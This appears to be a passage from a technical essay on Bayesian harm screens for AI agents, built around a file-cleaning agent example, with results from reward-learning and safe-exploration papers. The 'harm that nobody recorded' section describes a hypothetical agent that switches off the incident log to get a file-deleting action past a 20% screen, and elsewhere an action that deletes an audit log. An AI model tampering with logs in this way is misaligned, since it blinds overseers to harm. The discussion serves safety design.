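The noisy choice formula is fairly robust if the inferred and true reward functions only need to share the same optimal policies. The person then only has to take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the two reward functions must rank all policies alike, the formula tolerates a wrong β but no other error. A screen needs more than the best policy, because it must determine whether a suboptimal action is worse than the default. The assumption that people always choose optimally does worst, since it tolerates no error even when only the optimal policies need to match.

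The forgiving result also requires a wide range of candidate reward functions. With only R1, R2 and R3, each careless choice counts 8.7 nats against R2, and each careful one counts 1.3 nats in its favour. If the operator makes the careless choice more than 13% of the time, R1 eventually outweighs R2, even if most choices are careful.

Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities also breaks the guarantee. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two functions rank all policies alike. It proves that if either the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two functions are almost unrelated.

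Potential-based shaping explains the result for discounting. The added terms cancel only under the discount factor used to define them. If the true factor is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98, 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over at each step. Nothing in the data limits Φ, so if it is 100,000 in some state, entering that state changes the reward by 1,000 points.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. At β = 1, an operator who values each gigabyte at 0.001 points chooses freeing 1 GB over doing nothing 50.025% of the time, and one who values it at −0.001 does so 49.975% of the time. A small sample of choices can't distinguish the two operators, although their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. Requiring all reward functions to have the same overall size doesn't avoid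 the problem.

These are worst-case results for very large sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set might exclude the troublesome pairs, as long as it still contains the true function. So the theorems don't show that a screen with a few bounded features will fail.

### The more optimistic result

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also found that a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. However, their example changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

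Under stronger assumptions, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour

The error is measured in the reward function's parameters, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the states the person visits. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of an action curves as those parameters change. A more accurate model of people gives a stronger guarantee, because halving the divergence halves the bound.

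They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, but this bound can be too loose to guarantee anything useful. With five actions and rewards of at most 1, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.95 gives a bound of 100 nats.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated randomness or gave too little weight to later rewards, and small errors in the assumed behaviour led to small errors in the reward estimate. They then collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players. As they gradually moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards that policy, the reward estimate improved.

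The only unknown part of the reward in that game was the pad's horizontal position, a single number. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify one best-fitting reward function, but the two original file-cleaning examples don't identify one. Their result is a good reason to improve the model of how operators weigh files against gigabytes, but only once the examples include choices between the two.

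### When people had different options

The developers also have to know what else the operator could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger pack infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

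The careless file-cleaning example might have a similar explanation. Suppose the safe 2 GB clean-up wasn't available, and the operator's only alternative was to free 3 GB and lose two files. Losing one file was then the right choice under R2, and that choice raises R2's weight from 30% to 46%. But if the record lists the safe clean-up as the alternative, the same choice cuts R2's weight to 0.007%.

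Freedman and colleagues found that errors about a person's options can be most harmful when they add a better option that the person lacked and omit others that the person had. They simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds, with 24 trials for each type of error. Regret here is the reward lost compared with an agent that knew the person's real options.

| Error in the assumed options | Average regret |
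|---|---|
| Some real options missing, best option correctly included | 0.04 |
| Extra options added, best option really available | −0.04 |
| Some added and some missing, best option really available | −0.001 |
| Extra options added, including a best option the person lacked | 0.23 |
| Some added and some missing, including a best option the person lacked | 2.06 |

The median was zero for every type, so most errors changed nothing, and the last average depends heavily on a few very bad cases. In the worst of these, the person's choice was the worst of the assumed options, and the robot inferred the opposite of the truth.

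The near-zero averages partly follow from symmetry. If the person would choose the same thing from either set of options, and the actual and assumed sets are just as likely to be the other way round, the gains and losses cancel exactly. In practice, mistakes about people's options may not be symmetrical.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options, which makes the worst type of error less likely. But even if the developers list the safe clean-up as well as both harmful ones, R2's weight is still only about 0.013%. A better remedy is for the software to record what the operator could do and what was on the screen. If the record shows that the operator couldn't see which files had backups, the developers can treat the choice as being only about space, and R2's weight stays at 30%.

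### Easy situations and small groups

An example can be a sound choice in its own setting and still mislead in another. On a test server, losing a file that has no backup may do no harm. If the developers collect most of their examples there, careful operators will repeatedly choose 3 GB and one lost file, and the screen will then allow the same choice on servers where the file matters.

Repeated examples from one person cause a similar problem. Suppose an operator never learned to check for backups and makes the careless choice twice. If the developers assume that 5% of choices are independently random, R2's weight falls to 0.05%. If they instead assume that 5% of operators always choose at random, it falls only to 1%, because the second mistake adds little information about someone who may be careless every time.

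The group can be small even for published datasets. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, had three doctoral students in computer science do all the annotation for a test set. The researchers discarded 23% of the instances because the written criteria were invalid, then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. This left a cleaner test set of 3,725 comparisons, but discarding every disagreement would be risky for a screen. If one of three operators objects to losing files, that policy could remove all the comparisons that support R2.

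Keeping the conflicts without explaining them also has a drawback. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes some preferences as inherently ill-defined or not universal, and reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tends to teach reward models irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Recording the reason for each preference helped avoid this. Similarly, a file-cleaning screen could record the objection about backups with the comparison.

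### The prior depends on how the reward is written

Giving candidates equal weight already proved sensitive to the range of penalties. It also depends on how the developers write the same penalties down.

Suppose the penalty for losing a file is between 1 and 100 points. B frees 8 GB, so it is harmful if the penalty is above 8. If every penalty in the range is equally likely, B has a 93% chance of being harmful. But the developers might describe the same trade-off by how many files one gigabyte is worth, from 0.01 to 1. This range covers the same reward functions, but if every value in it is equally likely, B has a 12% chance of being harmful. A 20% limit therefore blocks B under the first description and allows it under the second, even though the evidence is the same.

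A well-founded prior can help. Skalse and Abate point out in their earlier paper that if the true reward function very probably belongs to some smaller set, and the learner favors that set, the model of people only has to work for the reward functions in it. The developers still need grounds for choosing the set, such as past incidents in which the cost of lost files is known.

### Preferences or irrationality

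People often choose a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity can't separate what people want from how poorly they pursue it.

A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function without making assumptions about the planner. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

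Preferring simple pairs doesn't help either, because several absurd pairs are very simple:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1

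Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these pairs need hardly anything more. A realistic explanation must also say how strong each human bias is in each situation, which probably makes it longer. They don't prove this last claim, but they support it by noting that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of questions.

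The result also depends on the programming language used to measure length. A contrived language could give the realistic explanation the shortest code, but choosing that language would require already knowing the answer.

Even if the realistic pair were simple, its opposite would be about as simple. The opposite pair combines the reversed reward function with a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever it is given, so it produces the same behaviour. In the noisy choice formula, R2 with β = 1 gives each choice the same probability as −R2 with β = −1. If the developers allowed both and gave them equal weight at the start, no number of examples would separate them. The usual requirement that β be positive is therefore an assumption about people, though a very reasonable one.

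Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think that a few simple ones might be enough. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Developers make another when they call an example trusted, because they are asserting that the choice was acceptable. This assumption rules out a reward function of −g paired with an operator who always does the worst thing according to −g, but it doesn't determine how often the operator makes mistakes.

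Developers can learn or assume some of the remaining biases. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Hong and colleagues also report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a biased person's choices can be more informative than an optimal expert's when the type of bias is known. For example, if developers know that an operator rushes late in the day, they can treat the operator's choices then as weaker evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument rules out learning everything from behaviour alone, but developers can still test for particular biases separately.

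### Harm that nobody recorded

The record of harm can be wrong even if every operator chooses well. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that the harm signal shows whether harm occurred with the theory that it shows whether someone or something recorded harm. As long as the record is accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weights.

If the record is wrong, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose an incident log omits a lost file. If the theory about recorded harm gave this omission a probability of nearly 100% and the theory about actual harm gave it only 1%, the second theory's weight falls about a hundredfold relative to the first. An agent that learns from such data could treat hiding harm as equivalent to avoiding it.

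For the file-cleaning agent, let r be the number of lost files recorded in the incident log. In all the data so far, r equals u, so g − 10r fits as well as R2. Suppose the developers split R2's weight between the two versions, 0.15 each, and the agent proposes action E, which switches off the log and then carries out B.

| Action | g | u | r | g − 10u | g − 10r | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
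| B | 8 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 30% |
| E | 8 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 8 | 15% |

A 20% limit blocks B but passes E, so the agent can get B past the screen by switching off the log first. A limited veto with α = 0.05 keeps both versions in the set, and g − 10u blocks E.

Bengio and colleagues prove that both theories stay in the veto set until the record fails, with probability approaching 1 as α approaches zero. If the true theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt whenever it comes, without having seen any tampering before.

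If the agent only switches off the log and deletes nothing, g − 10u applies no penalty, and the agent can then lose files without a record. The developers therefore need a candidate that penalises disabling or altering the log. The argument also covers only the first failure. Once false records enter the data, the theory about actual harm may lose its veto, so the developers should keep a separate record that the agent can't reach.

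### Errors in real preference data

Recent audits have found many doubtful labels in the comparisons that developers use to train and test reward models. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the test portion of HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human preferences between assistant replies. Its method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as unusual, and three language models then judged the labels.

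| Who judged the label wrong | Pairs | Share of the 450 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 191 | 42% |
| At least two of the three models | 118 | 26% |
| All three models | 38 | 8% |

The 191 pairs are 2.2% of the test set, and the 38 are 0.4%. If the judgements are correct, these are minimum error rates, because the models didn't judge every pair. But the fivefold range shows how much the estimate depends on the judge, and language models may share preferences that the original labellers didn't have.

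*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in several preference datasets with the scores of an independent reward model. The reward model gave the rejected response the higher score in a non-negligible number of pairs, and its scores matched the labels more often on programming tasks. These disagreements identify pairs worth checking, but they don't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

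Neither audit shows whether the mistakes fall at random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that variation in labels often follows a pattern, and proposes checking whether a labeller's judgements shift with the conditions of the work. For screening, the pattern of errors matters more than the overall rate, because a dataset with 2% errors can still be wrong in most of the few comparisons that involve a lost file.

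### An audit that would settle the question

Developers could measure the problem directly by checking how far the screen's verdicts depend on doubtful examples.

1. They remove each example in turn and recompute the verdicts, then do the same for each person's examples. Removing the careless choice restores R2's weight to 30% and blocks B.
2. Several people from outside the original group relabel the influential examples and a random sample of the rest. They don't see the old labels, but they do see every option that was available and which files had backups.
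3. The original operators repeat some choices a few weeks later. A reversal suggests a slip. If the operator makes the same choice again and others disagree, the cause may be a habit or a real difference in values.
4. The developers report error rates separately for comparisons that involve possible harm, and recompute the verdicts with the corrected labels, several models of choice and several priors.

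The random sample is needed because the first step can miss a mistake that several people share. Removing any one of those people changes little. The sample also has to be large enough. If reviewers find no errors in 100 randomly chosen comparisons involving lost files, the developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. That doesn't rule out an error rate of 2.5%, which was enough in the earlier calculation to cut the fitted penalty from 10 points to 4.7.

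To reduce this bias, the audit should include comparisons in which the benefit and the possible harm nearly balance. The choice between 2 GB and 3 GB with a lost file is so one-sided under R2 that occasional mistakes largely determine the estimate. The choice between B and doing nothing is closer. If the same operator makes that choice many times, the fitted penalty is 9.8 points and B stays blocked, even when the developers ignore the 5% of random choices.

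Bias would be a minor problem for the screen if its verdicts on harmful actions rarely changed when the developers corrected the labels, used other models of how people choose, or started from other reasonable priors. If a few examples or one person's habits decided many verdicts, the developers would need better examples before they could justify using the weights to allow an action that a candidate reward function scores badly.

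## How much useful action survives the filter

Most remedies for missing or biased candidates make the screen stricter. Extra features, larger possible penalties and a smaller α all let more candidates count against an action, sometimes wrongly. The result is overcaution, which means blocking harmless actions.

For the file-cleaning agent, the any-veto rule passes only proposal A, which frees 2 GB, although B would free 8 GB. If R1 is the true reward function, B is harmless, and blocking it gives up three-quarters of the space that could have been freed. Under the developers' weights, B averages 5 points and A only 2, so the veto lowers the average score by 3 points per decision. An agent that knew the true reward function would choose B under R1 or R3 and C under R2, and average 7.1 points.

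Critics and supporters of screening disagree about whether these losses shrink as the agent gains experience.

### Why false objections survive

Experience can refute an objection to an action only if it includes that action. While the screen blocks B, nobody finds out whether the lost file would have mattered. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models a cautious agent with the same limitation, which learns nothing about an action's reward when it abstains. Similarly, no amount of cleaning folders on other days can rule out R4, the reward function that penalises deletions on Tuesdays.

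Simple false objections are especially hard to remove. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, R4's weight depends on how much longer its description is than R1's. If the exception for Tuesdays adds 10 bits, R4 starts with 1/1,024 of R1's weight and keeps that ratio as long as both predict the same data. With R1 at 0.6, R4's weight is about 0.0006, so a limited veto with α = 0.0005 never drops it. Lowering α to keep an unlikely but correct candidate also keeps false ones of similar weight.

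Even actions that the agent performs every day can remain under suspicion. A candidate reward function might rate deletions as harmless up to the ten-billionth and disastrous after that. It is short to describe, and no realistic amount of data refutes it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites an earlier result that, under the standard simplicity prior, an agent's confidence that it will never receive a negative reward can grow more slowly than any computable function. Its confidence about the near future typically rises much earlier. A screen for harm within the next month can therefore approve far more actions than a screen for harm at any future time, but it may miss slow harms.

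### Trying a disputed action

The agent could test some disputed actions itself if the worst possible loss is small and it can see any harm afterwards. If R2 is true, the agent loses 4 points by trying B once instead of A. If B turns out to be harmless, the agent gains 6 points each time a similar choice comes up. Trying C is a worse gamble because the agent could lose 17 points and would gain only 3 each time.

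Liaw and Plaut study an agent that must make such choices without anyone to ask. In each round it sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Acting gives a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and the reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. Their algorithm acts only inside a trusted region around the familiar cases, and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm. It uses a larger region when the agent will run for longer.

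If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average loss per round approaches zero. The bound worsens exponentially with the number of features, so it is most useful when there are few.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution can't always succeed. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 equally unfamiliar rounds, and acting either earns 1 point every time or loses 999 points every time. If acting earns points, an agent that never acts misses out on 1,000. If acting loses points, an agent that tries once and then stops loses 999. If the two cases are equally likely, both strategies fall about 500 points short of the best possible score on average. More generally, when every situation is this unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that the average shortfall per round will approach zero.

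### When doing nothing does harm

Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is always safe. Suppose instead that the server's nightly backup needs 5 GB of free space, and that a failed backup subtracts 20 points from the score. Doing nothing now scores −20 and A scores −18. The scores for B and C don't change because both free enough space.

The default needs the same scrutiny as any other action, because the outcome depends on whether the candidates include this cost. If they do, the any-veto rule passes all three proposals, since C scores −15 even under R3, which is better than doing nothing. If they don't, the screen still blocks B and C, so the agent carries out A and the backup fails.

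Even when the candidates penalize inaction, the any-veto rule still favors it, because any one candidate can block an action, whereas doing nothing needs no approval. Suppose the developers add a candidate that subtracts 40 points for each lost file. It scores B at −32, below the −20 for doing nothing, so it blocks B. It would do this however small its weight, even though the other three candidates all score B at least 18 points above doing nothing.

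Supporters can reply that a system that sometimes can't act may still be useful. A file cleaner that frees 2 GB is better than none, and an AI system that can't be trusted to land a damaged aircraft could still help design a safer one. Developers can keep such systems away from emergencies. Similarly, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) suggests that, for agents that rely on human help, it may be better to avoid applications without a supervisor who is almost always safe.

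That reply works only if the developers accept the lost performance. An overcautious screen can still lead to the harm it was meant to prevent, because developers may loosen it when the agent does too little, for example by raising α, without new evidence that the additional actions it allows are harmless.

### Asking instead of blocking

Asking the operator a question can provide evidence that blocking an action does not. If the operator says that the agent may delete files without backups, R2 is no longer consistent with the trusted examples. B then passes the filter, and the agent frees 8 GB instead of 2 GB. The answer also applies to later clean-ups.

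The agent has to choose which question to ask first. The table compares two questions, on the assumption that the agent falls back on A if the answer is no.

| May the agent... | Chance of "yes" | Space freed after "yes" | Average gain over A | Largest possible shortfall after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete files without backups? | 70% | 8 GB | 4.2 GB | 3 GB |
| change shared settings? | 90% | 5 GB | 2.7 GB | 6 GB |

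The last column compares the agent's choice with the best action that the operator might still allow. After a "no" about files, for example, the agent frees 2 GB although C might have been acceptable, so it may free 3 GB less than it could have. Minimax-regret querying picks the question with the smallest figure in this column, which here is the question about files. Choosing by average gain picks the same question.

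The two methods can select different questions. If R2 had a weight of 0.8 and the other two had 0.1 each, the chance of a "yes" about files would fall to 20% and the average gain to 1.2 GB. Average gain would then select the question about settings, but minimax regret would still select the one about files, because it ignores the weights. A biased prior therefore can't affect minimax regret, but the operator may have to answer questions that will probably get a "no".

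In active inverse reward design, the designer compares several reward functions and picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in a given environment. In a batch version, the designer does this for several environments. One could be a folder containing files without backups and another a folder containing shared settings, so the choices would test R2 and R3 together. In the risk-averse version, the agent also penalises actions whose scores vary between the remaining candidates, so it stays cautious until the designer's choices resolve the disagreement.

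### Questions about imaginary actions

Questions about proposed actions come up only once the agent is at work. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a DeepMind method that collects human feedback before deployment. ReQueST uses a world model to generate hypothetical behaviour, has a person score each step, and trains an ensemble of reward models on the scores. This lets it learn about dangerous states without visiting them.

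ReQueST invents four kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour on which the reward models disagree most
- behaviour that they score highest, which may expose undeserved high scores
- behaviour that they score lowest, which adds examples of possible harm
- behaviour that is as different as possible from what the person has already seen.

The second kind could catch proposal D, which would delete an audit log and which no candidate rules out. A search for the highest score would find D quickly, and the operator could then object if the description identifies the file as an audit log.

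In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. Methods trained only on the agent's own behaviour never learned about the trap and crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of test runs. With enough questions, ReQueST's crash rate fell to zero, but the agent reached the goal in only about 60% to 80% of runs.

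In a car-racing game, ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Simulated users answered the questions in both tests, and the world models were fairly simple. Leike and Reddy note that world models are hard to obtain for complex visual settings.

### Acting only where the leading models agree

An agent can also use disagreement among candidates to decide, at every step, whether to act or hand over control. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this to an agent that copies a human demonstrator. Each candidate is a model of the demonstrator that gives the probability that the person would take each action.

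The agent works like the pessimistic predictor proposed as a remedy for weak KL penalties. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the I^α set assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that the agent asks the demonstrator to choose instead. It updates the weights only on the demonstrator's choices.

If the developers add the noisy choice formula with β = 0.5, R1, R2 and R3 become models of the operator. When the choice is between A and doing nothing, all three give A a probability of 73%, so the agent carries out A 73% of the time, does nothing 27% of the time and never asks. When the choice is between B and doing nothing, R1 and R3 give B a probability of 98% and R2 gives it 27%. The agent then carries out B 27% of the time, does nothing 2% of the time and asks the remaining 71% of the time.

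An operator who cared about the file and chose this carelessly would also delete it 27% of the time. The agent copies the operator's mistakes along with the good choices. With a much more careful operator, at β = 5, the agent would carry out B unasked about once in 22,000 times.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rarer over time. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, n is the number of available actions and w is the prior weight of the correct model, then

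expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ n × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum covers an unlimited number of steps but has a finite limit, so θ can't stay above any fixed level forever. With two actions, w = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the limit is about 1.5 million, which would allow nearly 12 million steps with at least a 50% chance of a question. Since α has to be smaller than w, the limit grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w, the correct model's weight, makes it 16 times as high.

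In a simulation, the imitator asked far fewer questions than the theorem's limit. It imitated a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the travel agent, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 questions per run, and no client left. Only three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked a question on about 4% of those steps. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the number of questions would be around 10⁵⁰.

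Another theorem concerns safety. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it stays unlikely with the imitator, as long as the correct model remains among the leading ones. The main weaknesses Cohen and colleagues name are the same as the limited veto's. The correct model may be missing, and nobody knows its weight when choosing α.

### A hundred candidates and a hundred questions

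A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the paper, describes a case with N hypotheses and N decisions where the agent has to ask almost every time. On one decision, every false hypothesis supports a catastrophic action and only the true one rules it out. On each of the other decisions, a single false hypothesis rules out the correct action.

For example, a disk might hold 100 types of file, only one of which would be disastrous to delete. There are 100 equally likely candidate reward functions, and each scores the deletion of a different type as disastrous and the rest as harmless. For any given type, 99 candidates score deletion as harmless and one scores it as disastrous, whether or not that type is actually the dangerous one.

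A majority vote would be right about 99 types but would destroy the one that matters. If the screen asks the operator instead, each approval rules out only one candidate, and the questions have to continue until the operator says no. With the types in random order, that takes about 50 questions on average and 99 at worst.

The number of questions in such a case is roughly proportional to 1/w. The commenter thinks that w is probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic model of a person, so the agent would in effect never stop asking. Ordinary Bayesian prediction has a much lower limit on errors, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

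Cohen accepted the conclusion and added that the bound in the paper is even worse, but he called the situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world. He expects that at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the true one would fail to predict even the first observation. Starting from 100 candidates, seven answers would be enough if each removed half of those remaining. The models left after this early phase may be ones that predict the person perfectly until they have a chance to do damage. The ratio that matters then is between the true model's weight and theirs, and it could be far less extreme than the original w.

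Another commenter sketches a method that depends directly on this ratio. It assumes that the deceptive hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true one has at least δ. For a choice between two actions, the agent adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses on each side. It acts if one side leads by more than ε or the other side has no weight left, and otherwise asks. The number of questions is roughly

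log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 1% and δ is 0.1%, this is about 17 questions, using a base-2 logarithm. The method doesn't help with the 100 file types, where the false candidates have a combined weight of 99% and the true one has 1%, so ε/δ is 99.

The sketch also assumes that the agent can safely follow the weighted majority of the honest hypotheses. For the file-cleaning agent, R1 and R3 have a combined weight of 0.7 and R2 has 0.3, so if ε is 10%, the agent carries out B without asking, even if R2 is right.

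The first commenter gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The commenter also warned that running many hypotheses at once may take far more computation than running one, and that if many systems use the same cautious method, they might all stop and wait at the same moment. For example, a new file format on 1,000 servers could make 1,000 file cleaners stop at once.

### Help when mistakes are permanent

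Plaut and colleagues don't use posterior weights. Their agent can instead ask a mentor, which may be a person or a system, to demonstrate the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. The 100 file types pose the same difficulty.

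However, the regret and the rate of questions both approach zero as the run gets longer if the mentor follows a policy from a class simple enough to learn by standard methods. Plaut and colleagues, who give this result, also assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Their agent mostly follows the policies that have matched the mentor so far. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever it has not seen the mentor take its intended action in a similar situation.

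How fast this happens depends heavily on the number of features. The table gives the main term of each bound for a run of a million steps. It omits constants and logarithms, so it shows only the trend.

| Features | Questions | Share of steps | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 37% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 72% | 0.52 |

The file-cleaning agent has three features, so these bounds alone wouldn't guarantee the operator much relief. The assumption about similar situations also fails for D, which has the same recorded features as a harmless clean-up, so the agent would treat D as familiar and go ahead.

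*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that also have to earn reward. The agent's actions can have permanent effects, and it can never start again. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who begins in the same state, so an agent that ruins its position early gets no credit for making the best of it later. Under similar assumptions, the average regret per step and the rate of questions both still approach zero.

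Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a very low reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. If L is 99 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1 forever, a 2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger the handover. The mentor only has to know one safe action and doesn't need to recognise every dangerous one.

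The agent also hands control to its mentors at random so that it can learn good strategies from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The mentors' share of the work shrinks toward zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the random handovers alone would leave mentors in control for nearly a fifth of the time around the millionth step, and for about 3% around the billionth. The agent's ideal form relies on a prior that no computer can calculate exactly.

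### Measuring the cost of caution

These theorems show that questions can become rare under certain conditions, but they don't predict how many a working agent would ask. Developers could measure this by running the main kinds of screen on the same tasks, with and without questions, in a simulator that records true harm. They would adjust each screen to miss the same share of harmful actions, such as one in 1,000. Otherwise, a screen could look efficient only because it lets more harm through.

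They would then measure how many harmless actions each screen blocks and how much value is lost. The two can differ widely. A screen that passes 99 clean-ups of 0.1 GB and blocks one of 90 GB blocks only 1% of the harmless actions but loses 90% of the space they would have freed. They would need about 900 harmless actions to estimate a blocking rate of around 10% to within two percentage points. In some tasks, doing nothing should also have bad consequences, as with the backup that needs 5 GB.

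Evaluators should record how many questions the agent asks per task over time, while new types of file keep arriving. The most informative figure is the number of questions per new type. If it stays close to 1, the agent is learning nothing general from the answers, as in the case of the 100 candidates. If it falls steadily, the agent is using each answer to decide many later cases.

The operators should be real people, because people who are questioned frequently may approve requests without reading them. The developers could include some proposals they know to be harmful and count how many the operators approve.

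The critics would be right if, at the agreed rate of missed harm, every screen either lost most of the available value or required questions about nearly every new type of file. Supporters would have a strong case if a screen kept, say, 90% of the value and needed fewer and fewer questions for each new type, while the operators still caught the harmful proposals.
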